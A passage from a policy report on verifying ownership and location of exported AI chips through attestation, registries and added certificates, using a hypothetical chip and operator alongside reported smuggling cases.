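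Suppose that on an average day 20 of the Johor company's 1,000 T9s are out of service, and that the company has secretly sold another five. A challenge to all 1,000 would get no answer from 25. An official who assumed that all 25 had been sold would be wrong about 20 of them, and one who assumed a technical fault would miss all five sales. If most repairs take about two weeks, a second challenge after two months should get an answer from nearly all of the first 20, but not from the five that were sold. The record for each chip should therefore include whether it answered the latest challenge, the date of its last valid answer, and any explanation the operator has given.

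An inspector can also look at which GPUs stop responding together. If all eight in a server stop in the same minute, that suggests a fault in the server. If only one stops, the inspector has a reason to ask to see it.

An answer is not proof of innocence either. In the relay from Johor to Shenzhen, all 1,000 chips answered promptly.

### When somebody has copied the key

Researchers with physical access to some server processors have extracted attestation keys from them. Anyone with a copy of such a key can use any computer to sign a report listing any firmware version, and a verifier can't distinguish that report from a genuine one.

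If nobody knows when the key was stolen, any earlier report signed with it may also be false. A registry can limit this damage by recording when it received each report, since a report that arrived before the thief had access to the chip is still good evidence.

Sakurai points out that the maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so a thief can't use it to impersonate a different chip. That protects cloud customers if the stolen key belongs to a chip outside the data centre they trust. It helps less with export control, because a dishonest operator would want to fake the identity of its own chip. The operator could sell the chip and keep a copy of its key in Johor. Timing the answers wouldn't reveal the sale, because they would still come from Johor.

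The makers consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products should prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the latest research doesn't change Intel's position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) states that AMD doesn't plan to provide mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which covers a different attack that also requires physical access, lists firmware fixes from December 2025 and describes them as an extra layer of defence.

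The makers' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server relies on the data centre's guards to keep attackers away from the hardware. Under export controls, the operator itself may be the attacker, and it employs the guards and can open any server. A registry should therefore treat a signed report as weaker evidence when the operator has a strong motive to cheat.

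Nvidia's GPU confidential computing depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that, for this reason, their attack also breaks GPU attestation. That explanation concerns the CPU's part in the process and doesn't mean that anyone has extracted the identity key from a GPU.

A theft calls for a quick response, but according to Sakurai, revocation by the maker can take time because somebody must first report the problem and the maker must then act. An organisation that has signed its own list of chips can withdraw an entry itself. A registry could also mark the identifier as doubtful on the day it hears of the theft.

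### Privacy and access to the record

A chip's owner and address should be left out of its certificate for a practical reason, which is that the certificate can't keep up when they change. Privacy is another reason, and it would apply even if they never changed. A certificate is useful only if verifiers can read it, and a chip's verifiers include tenants and competitors.

If a T9's certificate contained an owner and an address, a rival could rent one machine for an hour and learn who owned it. The rival could estimate the size of the owner's fleet by renting machines in many places. A thief could use the address to find a warehouse holding thousands of expensive chips. The owner couldn't undo the disclosure by revoking the certificate, because revocation marks it as no longer valid but doesn't delete the copies verifiers already have.

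Bronk and colleagues raise a concern about the signed ownership statements they propose. An Intel Platform Instance ID already lets people recognise the same server on different occasions. The statement adds the owner's name, so every recipient can link the server to its owner. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to consider whether that is acceptable before giving such statements to parties they don't trust.

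However, regulators can still have access to information that is kept from the public. The certificate can contain only the chip identifier, while a registry holds the owner, address and licence and controls who sees each. A customs officer might see only whether a T9 has a valid licence for Malaysia, an inspector could see the address, and a tenant might see nothing. Companies already divide information this way on a smaller scale. Intel describes how an employer can collect the permanent identifiers of its computers and keep its own list of which employee uses each one, without storing any names in the chips.

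A registry creates a privacy risk because a single break-in could expose every owner at once. Anyone who had collected chip identifiers for years could then match them all to their owners. Some protections against tracking also conflict with the purpose of a registry. For example, a factory reset stops outsiders from following an Intel server by its old identifier. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset when a server changes hands, but that is when an export official most needs to connect the old identifier with the new one. Both aims can be met only if the seller reports both identifiers to the registry and the registry keeps the connection confidential.

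## Adding owner, customer and licence through a registry

A registry can supply a chip's owner, customer and licence by collecting each fact from the people who know it. For the T9s going to Johor, Tarn knows the chip and board numbers, the seller and buyer know who owns the chips, and the Johor company knows where the machines are and who rents them. Some of these people may profit from lying, so the registry has to make false entries difficult to submit, or at least likely to be discovered later.

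### From the factory to the scrapyard

Tarn tests every board before shipping it. During the test, Tarn can challenge the T9, read the chip identifier and scan the serial number on the board's label, so that both numbers enter the registry together. The server maker later scans the label on the server and challenges the eight T9s inside. For an Nvidia GPU, the registry should store the fingerprint of the device identity key. For an Intel server with several processors, it should store each processor's registration ID, because the PPID can change.

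Each sale needs a registry entry from both the seller and the buyer. The seller names the buyer and lists the chips, and the buyer confirms their arrival. The seller remains answerable for the chips until then, which gives it a reason to chase a missing confirmation. Before confirming, the buyer should switch on a few boards and challenge them, or the confirmation will be no better evidence than a signed delivery note. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that a server maker, a distributor and a reseller may each handle a chip before the final customer receives it. One T9 could therefore change hands four times before anyone uses it.

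The exporter adds the licence number to the registry at the time of sale. A licence for 1,000 T9s doesn't identify individual chips, but the registry can list 1,000 chip identifiers under it and reject any more.

When the Johor company installs the T9s, it enters the site's address, and the registry sends each chip a challenge. A valid answer shows that the chip works, but not that it is in Johor, because the answer could be relayed from elsewhere. The address should therefore count only as the company's declaration until an inspector or a timed signal supports it.

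Closing an entry gives an operator another chance to cheat. An operator could secretly sell 200 T9s and report them as scrapped. A dead chip can't answer a challenge to prove which one it is, so Tarn or an inspector would have to take the board back or watch somebody destroy it. The registry should also keep the identifiers of scrapped chips, because if one ever answers a challenge, the report of its destruction was false.

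### Who writes and reads each field

| Field | Who writes it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier and exact product name | The chipmaker | Officials, inspectors, customs officers, the owner and a prospective buyer |
| Board and server serial numbers | The chipmaker and the server maker | The same people |
| Owner | The seller and the buyer, who must agree | Export officials and inspectors |
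| Owner's ultimate parent | The buyer, with documents | Export officials |
| Licence | The exporter, with confirmation from the licensing office | Export officials; customs officers see only whether it is valid |
| Operator | The owner | Export officials and inspectors |
| Site | The operator, and later an inspector | Export officials and inspectors |
| Large customers, with their parents and the number and model of chips they use | The operator | Export officials |
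| Date of the last valid answer | The registry's own software | The owner, the operator, officials and inspectors |
| Status: in transit, installed, under repair, stolen or scrapped | The owner or operator | Officials and inspectors; a prospective buyer sees only whether the chip is stolen or scrapped |

Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. A correction should appear as a new line with its own author and date, so an investigator can see what the Johor company declared in March even if it changed the entry in June.

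The customer field can't track every rental, since customers may come and go within hours. The operator could instead report any customer that rents more than a set amount, but a customer could stay below that threshold by splitting its work between several accounts or data centres. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) report that several members of an expert working group noted that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the reporting threshold might have to be a tenth of the amount regulators care about. For the November 2026 remote-access rule, that would mean reporting customers with about 76 H100s instead of 760. That many would fill fewer than ten servers, so operators would also report many universities and start-ups that had done nothing wrong.

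According to Tang and Tran, US licences for selling H200s to China already require the licensee to collect some of this information by identifying and documenting downstream users. The licensee must also restrict resale. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance effectively once the chips are in China.

### What researchers have proposed

The idea of a chip registry is older than the current bills. In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to set up a registry and inspect chips at random. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 US election, concluded that the Bureau could introduce compulsory registration immediately but might not have the money to enforce it.

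CNAS's June 2025 working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* suggests a leaner registry that would need no new budget or legal powers. Anyone who starts a transfer involving a foreign place or company would report it to the Bureau within a month if it included more than 100 items under export classification 4A090. The Bureau would keep the reports in a database.

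The threshold of 100 items leaves a large gap. If each server counts as one item, a transfer of exactly 100 servers with eight H100s each would go unreported. Those 800 GPUs have a total processing performance of about 12.6 million, which is enough to count as significant computing power under the remote-access rule. Under the CNAS proposal, whoever starts the transfer also supplies the information, and the buyer doesn't have to confirm it. The proposal would still be much better than nothing, because an investigator could compare the reports with licences and customs records.

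The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has focused on who would check the facts. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors accredited by the Bureau. The auditors would visit data centres at random, count the servers and inspect a few closely. The Bureau has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on exported goods of every kind. Grunewald estimates that the Bureau would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to oversee the auditors.

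*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists checks that could start within about a year. The Bureau, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry them out, although no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor could direct a video walk-through of a data centre, which costs less than a visit, but an operator might fake the video with AI. Exporters could search company records for hidden owners before a sale. Avellar cautions that this search can screen for owners before export but does not monitor ownership continuously, so the owner's name would still need updating afterwards.

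IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a central registry with timed signals. The signals would give a chip's approximate position, which could be compared with its expected location in the registry.

If the Bureau ran the registry, it would have to keep better records than it does now. The Bureau relies on visits called end-use checks to establish whether exported goods are where they should be. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the Bureau had not ensured that its data on these checks was complete (OIG, 2026). Documents from the checks could be lost because they were not stored centrally, and staff had not submitted evidence from inspections to their supervisors for review. A registry would have the same weaknesses unless it had staff assigned to follow up on chips that fail to report and sales that are not confirmed.

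### Registries that already list processors

Google has a public "confidential host registry" for its machines, according to Flashbots, a research group that works on blockchains. A cloud customer can look up the PPID from an Intel certificate to learn whether the machine belongs to Google. An export registry could similarly allow lookups of one identifier at a time without publishing the whole list.

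The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database that covers more than one provider. The alliance shares its name with the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, but relies on checks of the data centre itself. *Proof of Cloud*, an explainer from iExec, a company in the field, describes facilities with biometric locks and armed guards. Several members of the alliance must approve a machine before its hardware identifier and location are added to a permanent public record.

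The alliance's software shows how a verifier uses the record. As described in Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, it works as follows:

1. The server receives a signed report from an AMD or Intel processor and checks it.
2. It extracts the chip identifier or the PPID.
3. It looks for the identifier on a list of verified providers and on a list of blocked machines.
4. If the machine is verified and not blocked, the server issues a signed token.

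The project is small, and it lists server processors, not GPUs. In December 2025 zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, expected to add a sixth machine within weeks.

Gaps also matter less in a list of trusted machines than in an inventory for export control. If a factory reset gives an Intel server a new PPID, the server drops off the alliance's list, a cautious tenant refuses to use it, and nobody is harmed. In an export registry the same gap would help a smuggler, so an official needs to follow up whenever a machine stops responding under its registered identifier.

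### How many chips to challenge

Software could challenge every chip at a site over the network. An inspector who wants to rule out a relay has to disconnect each server first, and will usually have time for only a sample.

Suppose a site has 10,000 registered chips and 200 are missing. The inspector picks 150 identifiers at random from the registry and asks each of those chips to answer. Each pick has a 98% chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 150 are there is about

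0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

and the inspector finds a gap about 95% of the time. Smaller gaps are much harder to find:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that 150 challenges find a gap | Challenges needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | About 150 |
| 50 | 53% | About 580 |
| 10 | 14% | About 2,600 |

Failing to detect that ten H100s are missing may not matter much, since ten provide little more than 1% of the remote-access rule's threshold. A smuggler could take ten chips from each of 100 sites, but 150 challenges at every site would then reveal missing chips at about 14 of the sites.

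The inspector should choose individual chips rather than whole servers. Suppose the 200 missing chips were all the GPUs in 25 servers. Testing every GPU in 19 randomly chosen servers would save time and challenge 152 chips, but would have only about a 32% chance of including one of the empty servers. Choosing 150 chips at random from across the site would keep the chance of picking a missing chip at about 95%, but would require much more walking.

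The list of machines must come from the registry, and the operator shouldn't see the selection in advance. If the operator chose the machines, it would choose ones that worked.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector can distinguish a missing chip from a broken one. If 2% of the chips at this site were out of service on an average day, a sample of 150 would include about three that didn't respond, even without any theft. The inspector has to see each unresponsive board, compare its label with the registry, and try it in a working server if possible. A dead board should go back to the maker, which can confirm that it is genuine.

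Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. Grunewald presumably assumes that a visit to the right site would detect the diversion. That is reasonable if an operator has emptied the building, but 150 challenges would have only a 1.5% chance of finding one missing chip among 10,000. Counting servers wouldn't help either if the operator had replaced them with replicas.

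### The dummy servers in the March 2026 case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia GPUs to China. The Justice Department's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, the company posed as the end user, had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

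The manufacturer is Super Micro, which is not a defendant. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. The account below is based on prosecutors' allegations.

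When Super Micro's compliance staff audited a warehouse in August 2025, they saw dummy servers, which the Justice Department describes as non-working physical replicas. The defendants staged thousands of these during the scheme, after the real servers had left for China.

In December, the Commerce Department inspected the company's purchases. Before the visit, Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same dummies, removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and attached them to the dummies and their boxes. They then put the dummies back into the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. AsiaOne reports that Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

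An inspector with access to a registry could have exposed the dummies by reading the serial number on a sticker, looking up the GPUs that belonged in that server and asking them to sign a nonce. A replica without a working GPU has no key, so it can't produce a signature. Even if the defendants had used real but cheaper servers, the signatures would have come from the wrong chips, because the keys stay in the original GPUs when a sticker is moved.

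The inspector would have needed some equipment, because even genuine servers can't be tested while they are in their boxes. The indictment covers B200, H100 and H200 GPUs. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, is easier to check than the other two, which need a confidential virtual machine. An inspector could have taken ten boxes at random to a test bench with no network connection. If half the servers in the warehouse had been dummies, the chance of finding at least one dummy would have been 99.9%. The test would not have shown where the real servers were.

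A registry might also have revealed a problem before either visit. If it had required every GPU to answer a first challenge within 60 days of delivery, many of those shipped by mid-May would have been overdue by mid-July, a few weeks before the August audit. The defendants could have asked for more time, but they would have had to explain why a customer had not unpacked servers it had bought for hundreds of millions of dollars.

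The indictment also describes ways of getting around human checks. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises allegations that the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that one auditor was enjoying himself elsewhere at the buyer's expense when he should have been on site. A friendly auditor who signs off an empty warehouse still can't forge a GPU's signature on a nonce that the registry has just chosen. But the auditor could help relay the challenge to the real GPU in China, so high-risk sites should get a second inspector from a different organisation.

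### Shell companies

A registry is weaker against a shell company that takes delivery of the chips it orders. CNAS describes a case, uncovered by the news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, with a website and an email address, and rented data centre space to house the GPUs in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the GPUs were shipped to China.

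Every early entry in a registry would have looked right. The shell company would have confirmed the sale, and the GPUs would have responded from a real data centre. Monthly challenges might not have revealed that the GPUs had left until a month later. The owner entry would have been formally correct but useless, since the shell company did hold title to the chips.

Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, according to CNAS, but exposing one can take investigators years. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand.

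The registry can still make shell companies harder to use. Each seller sees only its own customers, but the registry would show if five new companies with the same director had each bought 500 GPUs. Sellers could also deliver large orders to new companies in stages. If the broker's company had received 240 H100s first and the rest only after six months of valid answers, it would have had to run a real data centre for half a year or give up 90% of the order.

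CNAS argues that current rules encourage exporters to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. If sellers had to name the buyer's ultimate parent in a registry and remained liable for careless answers, they would instead have a reason to pay for the kind of ownership search that Avellar describes.

### Out-of-date, false and missing entries

The simplest way for an entry to become wrong is for nobody to update it. If the Johor company sells its T9s and leaves them in the same racks, no challenge will reveal the change of owner. The registry could ask owners to confirm their entries every three months and show the date of the last confirmation next to the name. It could also hold the registered owner responsible for whatever happens to the chips, giving the seller a strong reason to report the sale.

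Resale abroad is harder to control because the buyer may be outside the reach of US courts. A buyer in Shenzhen will not confirm a purchase it was not allowed to make. The chips will then stop responding, or respond only through a relay, and the last registered owner will have to account for them. If that owner was a shell company with no assets, the investigator can turn only to its directors and the company that sold it the chips.

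Insiders can write false entries too. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers. If one employee at a chipmaker could change any entry, bribing that person would be cheaper than building thousands of dummies. Two people from different companies should therefore have to approve any change to a chip's recorded owner, site or scrapped status.

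Chips sold before the registry opened are a bigger problem. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody will register those voluntarily. Honest owners could register their older chips by answering a challenge, since the chips already contain the keys, but a dishonest owner could relay the challenge to a smuggled chip and register it at a false address. For older chips, the registry should ask for the original invoice and send an inspector to large sites. It could also make registration a condition of warranty repairs or of buying newer chips. The unregistered chips would matter less as they aged, though they could take years to wear out.

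Finally, a chipmaker might refuse to share its list of identifiers, perhaps to hide its sales figures from competitors. Others could still build the registry by recording chips as they find them, as the Proof of Cloud Alliance is doing. An inspector can check a T9's certificate against Tarn's public root key without Tarn's help, then add the chip's identifier to the list. But this list would contain only chips that somebody has already found. If Tarn shipped 1,000 T9s to Johor and the company presents 900, all 900 will pass, and the inspector will have no identifiers for the other 100.

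The Bureau could at least tell from the quantity on the export licence that 100 were missing. To identify them, it could require the maker to submit the identifiers with each shipment as a condition of the licence. The maker could submit them confidentially, so competitors would learn nothing about its sales.

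## Certificates that an owner or auditor can add after sale

An owner could sign its own certificate rather than rely on a registry alone. The Johor company might certify that it owns a certain T9, and an auditor might certify that the same T9 answered a challenge in Johor on 5 December. Anyone with the signer's public key could check either statement without asking the registry, and a clerk couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature. AMD's csp_id also names a company, but AMD signs it, and only for cloud providers.

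The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity provisioning describes how to add an identity certificate to a device after sale. It is meant for data-centre operators and their tenants, but an auditor could follow the same steps.

### From a key to a stored certificate

CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies the draft to Caliptra, an open-source design for a security block that chipmakers can build into their own chips. If the T9 contained Caliptra, the Johor company would add its certificate like this:

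1. It challenges the T9 and checks Tarn's certificate chain, which is in slot 0. (A slot is a place in the device's memory for one chain.)
2. It asks which keys the T9 can offer and which slot is for the owner.
3. It chooses a key, sends a nonce and asks for a certificate signing request, a standard message that contains the public key.
4. The T9 puts the request and the nonce into a token and signs the token with a key that chains back to Tarn.
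5. The company checks the token, then signs a certificate for the chosen key.
6. It writes the certificate to slot 2. The T9 accepts it only from someone with the credential for that slot.
7. It reads the slot back to check the result. From then on, a verifier can ask the T9 to answer with the owner's chain instead of Tarn's.

Step 4 is the draft's main addition. SPDM already has a command that returns a signing request, but only the new key signs it. That proves the sender holds the key, but the key could be on a laptop instead of in the device. The draft adds a signature from a key that the company can already trace to Tarn. Some devices can't sign a request with the chosen key, so they fill the request's signature field with zeros, and the company relies on the token's signature alone.

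SPDM allows eight certificate slots, numbered 0 to 7. By default, Caliptra reserves slot 0 for the maker, slot 2 for the owner and slot 3 for a tenant, and leaves slot 1 unused. An auditor could use slot 1, but Caliptra has credentials only for the maker, the owner and the tenant, so the firmware would need to add credentials for the auditor. Sharing the owner's slot would be a mistake because the owner could overwrite the auditor's certificate.

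Without the credentials, an intruder could install a false certificate, fill a slot that someone else needs, or wear out the flash memory by writing to it repeatedly. CHIPS Alliance considered having owners add certificates in a secure room and then lock the device permanently, but rejected this because it would make resale difficult. Before a chip reaches its production state, Caliptra accepts a publicly known test credential for all three parties. An auditor should therefore check that a T9 is in the production state before relying on anything in its owner slot.

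The slot is convenient, but these certificates don't have to be stored in it. The Open Compute Project recognises that they could reach verifiers in other ways, although storing them on the device is often the most practical. An auditor could sign a certificate today for an H100's device identity key and keep it in a registry. Nvidia wouldn't have to change anything, and the signature would be just as valid as if the certificate were on the GPU. The ownership statements that Intel's engineers have proposed are also separate documents.

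### When a firmware update disables the certificate

The issuer has to decide which of the device's keys to certify. Caliptra offers three, and each depends on more of the chip's state than the one before:

| Key | What the chip derives it from | What disables a certificate for it |
|---|---|---|
| LDevID (local device identity) | The built-in secret and a random value that the buyer can burn into fuses | A new random value |
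| FMC alias key | The same, plus the first stage of firmware and the owner's configuration | Also a change to either of those |
| RT alias key | The same, plus the main firmware | Also an update to the main firmware |

Suppose a tenant certifies the FMC alias key of a T9 it rents. As long as the T9 can answer with that key, the tenant knows that the first-stage firmware and the owner's configuration are the same as when the tenant signed the certificate. If the Johor company updates that firmware, the T9 derives a different key and can no longer use the certificate. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation.

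A deactivated certificate hasn't expired and isn't on any list of revoked certificates, so if the company reinstalls the old firmware on Friday, the old key returns and the certificate works again. That is harmless if the update was just unpopular, but dangerous if it fixed a security flaw, because the vulnerable T9 will again pass the tenant's check. To prevent this, the tenant has to revoke the certificate separately, and the draft doesn't cover revocation.

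An ownership certificate should survive firmware updates, so the LDevID is a better choice than the RT alias key. If the Johor company certified the RT alias key and updated its 1,000 T9s four times a year, it would have to issue 4,000 new certificates a year. An official who wasn't told about an update might also think a chip was missing when only its certificate had been disabled.

The LDevID also protects a buyer against theft in the supply chain. Someone who copied the T9's built-in secret before delivery could reproduce the key Tarn certified, but couldn't work out the LDevID once the Johor company had added its own random value. This protection doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner, because the owner has both the chip and the random value.

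A new owner could also disable the old certificate by adding a fresh random value, if the chip has fuses left to hold it. The registry could still identify the T9 because the key that Tarn certified in slot 0 would stay the same, whereas it may be unable to identify an Intel server after a factory reset.

### What the draft leaves unfinished

Four parts of the Open Compute Project's draft still contain the placeholder "TODO". They cover how to find out which keys a device has, how to install a certificate, how to ask for a particular certificate during attestation, and what changes under confidential computing. The seven steps above require the first three, so CHIPS Alliance had to define its own methods for Caliptra, and another chipmaker could define different ones.

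In October 2025, Fabrizio Damato, an AMD engineer who contributed to the draft, proposed text for some of the gaps. The proposal, *Device Identity Provisioning*, would add commands for writing and reading certificates, and would let a company address "the owner's certificate" without knowing the slot number. In the discussion, one reviewer was still unsure whether to adopt the new write command or keep SPDM's existing one. The choice affects anyone writing software now, because a program that sends one command won't work on a device that accepts only the other.

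In *device-identity-provisioning*, Damato (2026) describes how a company could discover a device's keys. The company would send the usual request with key number 0, which no real key can have, and the device would return a signed list of its keys and what each depends on. This proposal was still open in June 2026.

Damato's second proposal would also require the token in step 4 to be signed. The existing draft lets the company ask for an unsigned token, which proves nothing about where the key is. Damato added the requirement after a reviewer objected. Until the group adopts that change, an auditor who receives a token from somebody else should check that it is signed.

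### Which Nvidia devices have spare slots

Nvidia's BlueField-3 network hardware holds Nvidia's own certificate chain in slot 0, and customers can add theirs in additional slots, according to the company's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. The same is true of three generations of its network cards, according to *ConnectX7 Certificates*, *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, also from Nvidia.

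| Device | Can a customer add a certificate chain? |
|---|---|
| BlueField-3, ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 | Yes, in slots other than 0 |
| External roots of trust for NVSwitches, management controllers, CPU firmware and programmable chips | No |
| H100 and Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia doesn't document it |

It is less clear how a customer installs a chain on the network devices. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists eight supported commands, all from SPDM 1.1, and none of them writes a certificate. Nvidia must have another way to install one, perhaps through its own management tools. An auditor can also have trouble reading a customer's chain. The auditor can ask a BlueField's management controller for signed measurements, but NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* limits these requests to slot 0, so the auditor would get Nvidia's chain even if the owner had installed its own.

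NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) permits only attestation certificates from Nvidia for the external roots of trust beside components such as NVSwitches.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether GPUs have slots for certificates added after sale. The five-certificate chain that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 leads only to Nvidia's root. Nvidia's open-source GPU driver, in code dated 2022 to 2024, uses the default certificate slot to open its secure session with the GPU. Neither fact rules out other slots, since a driver doesn't have to request chains it doesn't use.

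A researcher could ask a GPU for its "digests", which are fingerprints of the certificate chains in its slots. Under SPDM 1.1, the response covers only filled slots, so an empty spare slot would look the same as no slot. Nvidia's published Blackwell sample uses version 1.1, whereas Caliptra's procedure requires 1.3 or later. Even if a GPU has the memory for a second chain, Nvidia might have to update its firmware before an owner could use it as the draft intends.

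Certifying the network cards would be a poor substitute. The Johor company could put ownership certificates on every ConnectX card in its servers, but someone could still remove the GPUs and leave the cards behind. Until Nvidia documents a slot for these certificates on its GPUs, owners and auditors should keep GPU certificates in a registry.

### Platform certificates, ownership vouchers and asset tags

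The idea of signing a later statement about a machine is older than the Open Compute draft. Three earlier forms record things that an ownership certificate might leave out:

| Form | What is signed | Who signs it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform certificate | A list of a server's parts, tied to its serial number and security chip | Usually the server's maker; whoever changes the server can sign an update | Someone replaces a part and nobody signs an update |
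| Ownership voucher | The public key of the next holder | Each holder in turn, starting with the maker | Someone sells the device without adding an entry, or the owner replaces the device's credentials |
| Asset tag | A place or other label for one server | The data centre's operator or its tagging service | Someone moves the server and nobody changes the tag |

The platform certificate is the most relevant to GPUs because it could record which boards are in a server. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) has the certificate identify the server by its serial number and by the certificate of its security chip, the TPM. The server's maker could also list the serial numbers of all eight GPU boards, which the GPUs' own certificates leave out. An entry for a part can also point to that part's own platform certificate, so a rack's certificate could point to those of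 its trays.

The platform certificate has no key, so the TPM answers challenges for the server. If someone sells the server's eight GPUs and installs weaker ones, the TPM will answer as before, and the signature on the certificate's list of components will still be valid. The 2020 version introduced a "delta" certificate for recording changes, but it relies on the repairer to issue one honestly. An inspector should treat the platform certificate as a record of what was installed when it was issued, and challenge each GPU separately.

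The ownership voucher comes from FIDO Device Onboard, a standard for connecting new equipment to its owner's systems. Tarn would store a fingerprint of its public key in the T9 and start a voucher for it. When Tarn sold the T9 to the leasing company in Singapore, it would sign an entry containing the leasing company's public key. The leasing company would then sign an entry containing the Johor company's public key. When the T9 first started up in Johor, it would check every signature back to Tarn's key, and then check that the company it had connected to held the private key matching the last public key in the voucher.

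A seller extends a voucher by signing a file, so the T9 can stay in its box, switched off. That would suit AI chips, which pass through long chains of distributors and resellers. But the voucher lists keys, which needn't have company names attached. It is also designed for a device's first start-up. Once the Johor company takes control of the T9, it can replace the credentials inside, and the factory's voucher will no longer work. A later sale needs a new voucher, but a smuggler can sell the running machine without one.

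In 2015 NIST, the US standards agency, published work on trusted geolocation that used asset tags. An administrator writes a label for a server, such as a country, and the server's TPM stores a fingerprint of it. The server includes this fingerprint in its signed measurements each time it starts, so cloud software can avoid scheduling a customer's work by mistake on a machine with the wrong tag. But if the Johor company ships the server to Shenzhen and leaves the tag alone, the server will keep reporting Malaysia, because the TPM can only show that the tag hasn't changed.

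### What an added certificate is worth to a regulator

Suppose the Johor company sends an export official ownership certificates for 1,000 T9s, and every signature is valid. The official learns that the holder of a certain private key has claimed 1,000 public keys.

The official should first check that the claimed keys are in T9s, because the company could have sold a T9, generated a key on a laptop and signed a certificate for that key. To check, the official should ask for the token from step 4, made with a nonce that the official chose, which shows that a genuine T9 attested to the key. The official can repeat the check later by requesting both certificate chains from the T9. On Caliptra, the chains from Tarn and from the owner should end in the same signing key, and a laptop would have no chain from Tarn.

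Someone can claim a genuine T9 without owning it. Caliptra requires a credential to write to a slot, but not to ask for a signing request. A tenant who could send that request to a rented T9 might get a valid token and issue an ownership certificate for a chip that belongs to the Johor company. A certificate that the T9 returns from its owner slot is better evidence than one that arrives by email, because whoever installed it had the owner's credential, but it still doesn't prove legal title.

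The remaining question is the company's identity, since anyone can create a root key in a few seconds and put any company's name on its certificate. The draft was written for data-centre operators, who don't have this problem because each trusts its own root key, whereas a regulator would be trusting a key that somebody else created.

The licensing office could close most of this gap by certifying the companies' keys. It would check the Johor company's registration papers, directors and ultimate parent, make sure the person presenting the key was entitled to act for the company, and then sign a certificate for that key. The Open Compute Project sets no limit on the number of certificates between the root and the device, so the chain could run from the licensing office to the Johor company to the T9. The device doesn't have to store the intermediate certificates, so the office would have to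 publish them.

If the office later found that the company had lied, it could revoke that one certificate. All 1,000 ownership certificates below it would then be invalid to any verifier that checks for revocation.

The office would have to repeat its checks, because a company can be sold without changing its key. If a Chinese firm bought the Johor company, every signature would remain valid, but the new ownership could make the T9s subject to the November 2026 remote-access rule. Certificates that expired after a year would force an annual review. The office should also require companies to report a change of parent within days.

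Requiring the seller's signature, as an ownership voucher does, would also help. If the leasing company had to sign the transfer of each T9 to the Johor company, a stranger couldn't claim the chips alone. But two companies under the same hidden owner could still sign for each other. Signatures can't expose a shell company whose papers are in order, so the office would also need investigators.

An accredited auditor's certificate avoids some of these problems, because the regulator already knows who the auditor is and can make sure it has the auditor's correct key. The certificate can also remain true after a sale if it records what the auditor observed on a given date, such as "On 5 December 2026 this T9 answered our challenge in Johor, and the company showed us an invoice for it." If it said only "This T9 belongs to the Johor company", it would become false when the company sold the T9.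 An official who reads the dated statement ten years later can decide how much to rely on it given its age.

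## Establishing where a chip is

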